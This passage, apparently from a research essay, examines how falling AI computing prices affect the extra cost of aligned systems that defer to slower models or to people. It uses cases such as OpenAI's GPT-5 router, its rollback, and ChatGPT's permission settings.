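This result depends on the price trend, and Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, leave open whether prices will keep falling. They also find that the price of a given level of performance falls more slowly as that level ages, from a rate of 75-fold a year when it is new to 4.7-fold a year two years later. At these rates, falling prices would offset a doubling of cost in about two months for a new capability, but would take more than five months for one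 that has been available for two years.

Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the yearly fall at between 5-fold and 10-fold for a given level of performance. It also cites earlier work in which the rate was 3.2-fold on one mathematics test and 24.5-fold on another.

The sharpest disagreement comes from Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, which combines 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores to track what the market charges for a given quality. Prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, which means they roughly halved. At that rate, delays are much longer:

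| Overhead | Delay if prices fall 13-fold a year | Delay if they fall 5-fold | Delay if they halve, as Zhu estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 100% | 3 months | 5 months | 11 months |
| 900% (ten times the cost) | 11 months | 17 months | 3 years |

The methods measure different things. Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, whereas Zhu's index tracks posted prices across 86 providers. Zhu's result is also sensitive to the choice of tests. Excluding benchmarks with signs of contamination (models may have seen the questions during training) hardly changed the ranking of models but moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the estimated decline.

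Zhu also found that the price of a *completed task* had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell. If that price stays flat, an aligned system with a 10% overhead will still cost 10% more next year than its rival costs today.

A reader's comment on Roodman and Bye's article gives a reason to expect this in practice. Real work requires retries, checks and often a person to sign off on the result, and the commenter expected the cost of these to fall much more slowly than the cost of reaching a benchmark score. Another commenter pointed out that AI companies have been selling at a loss, so investors may be subsidizing some of the fall in prices. Developers of an aligned system can't count on that part of the trend to lower its costs.

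The conversion fails when the aligned system consults people. Suppose a fast call costs 1 cent and consultations add an average of 1 cent per question, an overhead of 100%. If computing becomes 13 times cheaper in a year while wages stay the same, the fast call costs 0.08 cents and the aligned system costs 1.08 cents. The overhead has risen to 1,300%, and the system still costs more than the rival's original 1 cent. That will remain true unless it consults people less often or uses less of their time.

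### What OpenAI did with slow answers

There is little evidence about how much extra cost companies will bear, but OpenAI's GPT-5 router is one long-running example. Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman promoted it as a remedy for a confusing list of models.

With the router, the daily share of free users who reached a reasoning model rose more than sevenfold. Both kinds of answer were already free for these users, so price can't explain why so few had chosen the slower one before. They may have disliked the wait. But The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* observes that most users don't know the models differ. If so, their earlier choices reveal little about what they wanted. A default setting can therefore change the deferral rate severalfold even when the questions stay the same.

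Besides computing costs and users' stated preferences, a drop in daily users may have led OpenAI to withdraw automatic switching for free users and Go subscribers in December 2025. The Decoder, drawing on reporting by *WIRED*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router, which suggests OpenAI was more willing to pay for slow answers where subscriptions brought in more revenue.

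Nobody outside the company can tell how much each reason mattered. If the wait was the main reason, a low computing bill wouldn't have saved the router, and an aligned system that deferred as often as the router did might lose users even if its consultations were free.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company shortened the standard thinking time in January 2026 because users preferred faster responses, and made another small cut in February. In March it made automatic switching an option in a settings menu. In October it introduced a version of GPT-6 that can start answering while it is still thinking and add findings later. An amplified system could likewise show the fast model's answer at once and correct it when the slow system finishes, at least for questions where nobody acts on the first answer immediately.

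Some customers will pay a lot for a better service. In September 2026 OpenAI launched a $500-a-month plan whose main attractions are higher usage limits and a faster version of its GPT-6 Astra model. The plan's price is weak evidence of what its buyers would pay for alignment, because they are paying for capability and speed.

The closest case to paying for safety is the router's deferral of users in distress to reasoning models, even though the cheaper model would otherwise have given many of them a quick answer.

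OpenAI soon ended this arrangement. On October 3, 2025, it announced that it had trained GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, to handle these conversations as well as the reasoning model did, and it began sending them to Instant so that people would get help sooner. Iterated amplification aims for a similar sequence, in which a slower system handles tasks the fast model does poorly until the fast model learns to do them alone. The December rollback probably removed less slow safety reasoning than The Decoder's account implies, since OpenAI had moved these conversations to the fast model two months earlier.

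The episode shows that a large company will accept slower answers for a safety reason, at least for a while and for a small class of conversations. It doesn't show how much OpenAI would have paid to keep deferring, because the company published no costs and judged that the fast model was ready and it no longer needed to defer. That judgment is open to doubt because OpenAI had a strong incentive to stop deferring, and ordinary tests can easily miss rare, serious failures.

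Companies can also spend less on a check by leaving some of the work to users. In January 2026, OpenAI began using a model to predict which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18, so that it could apply extra protections. OpenAI pays to run the model, but adults whom it mistakes for teenagers spend their own time correcting the error, which they can do by sending a selfie to a verification service.

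ChatGPT's permission settings go further and let users choose the deferral rate. Since June 2026, users have been able to choose whether ChatGPT asks before every use of a connected app, before any change, or only before important changes. Each question costs OpenAI very little, but it interrupts the user. An aligned system could use the same method for decisions its user understands, such as whether to send an email. Asking the user would be a poor substitute for the slow system on questions the user can't judge, and users who tired of the interruptions could choose the setting with the fewest questions.
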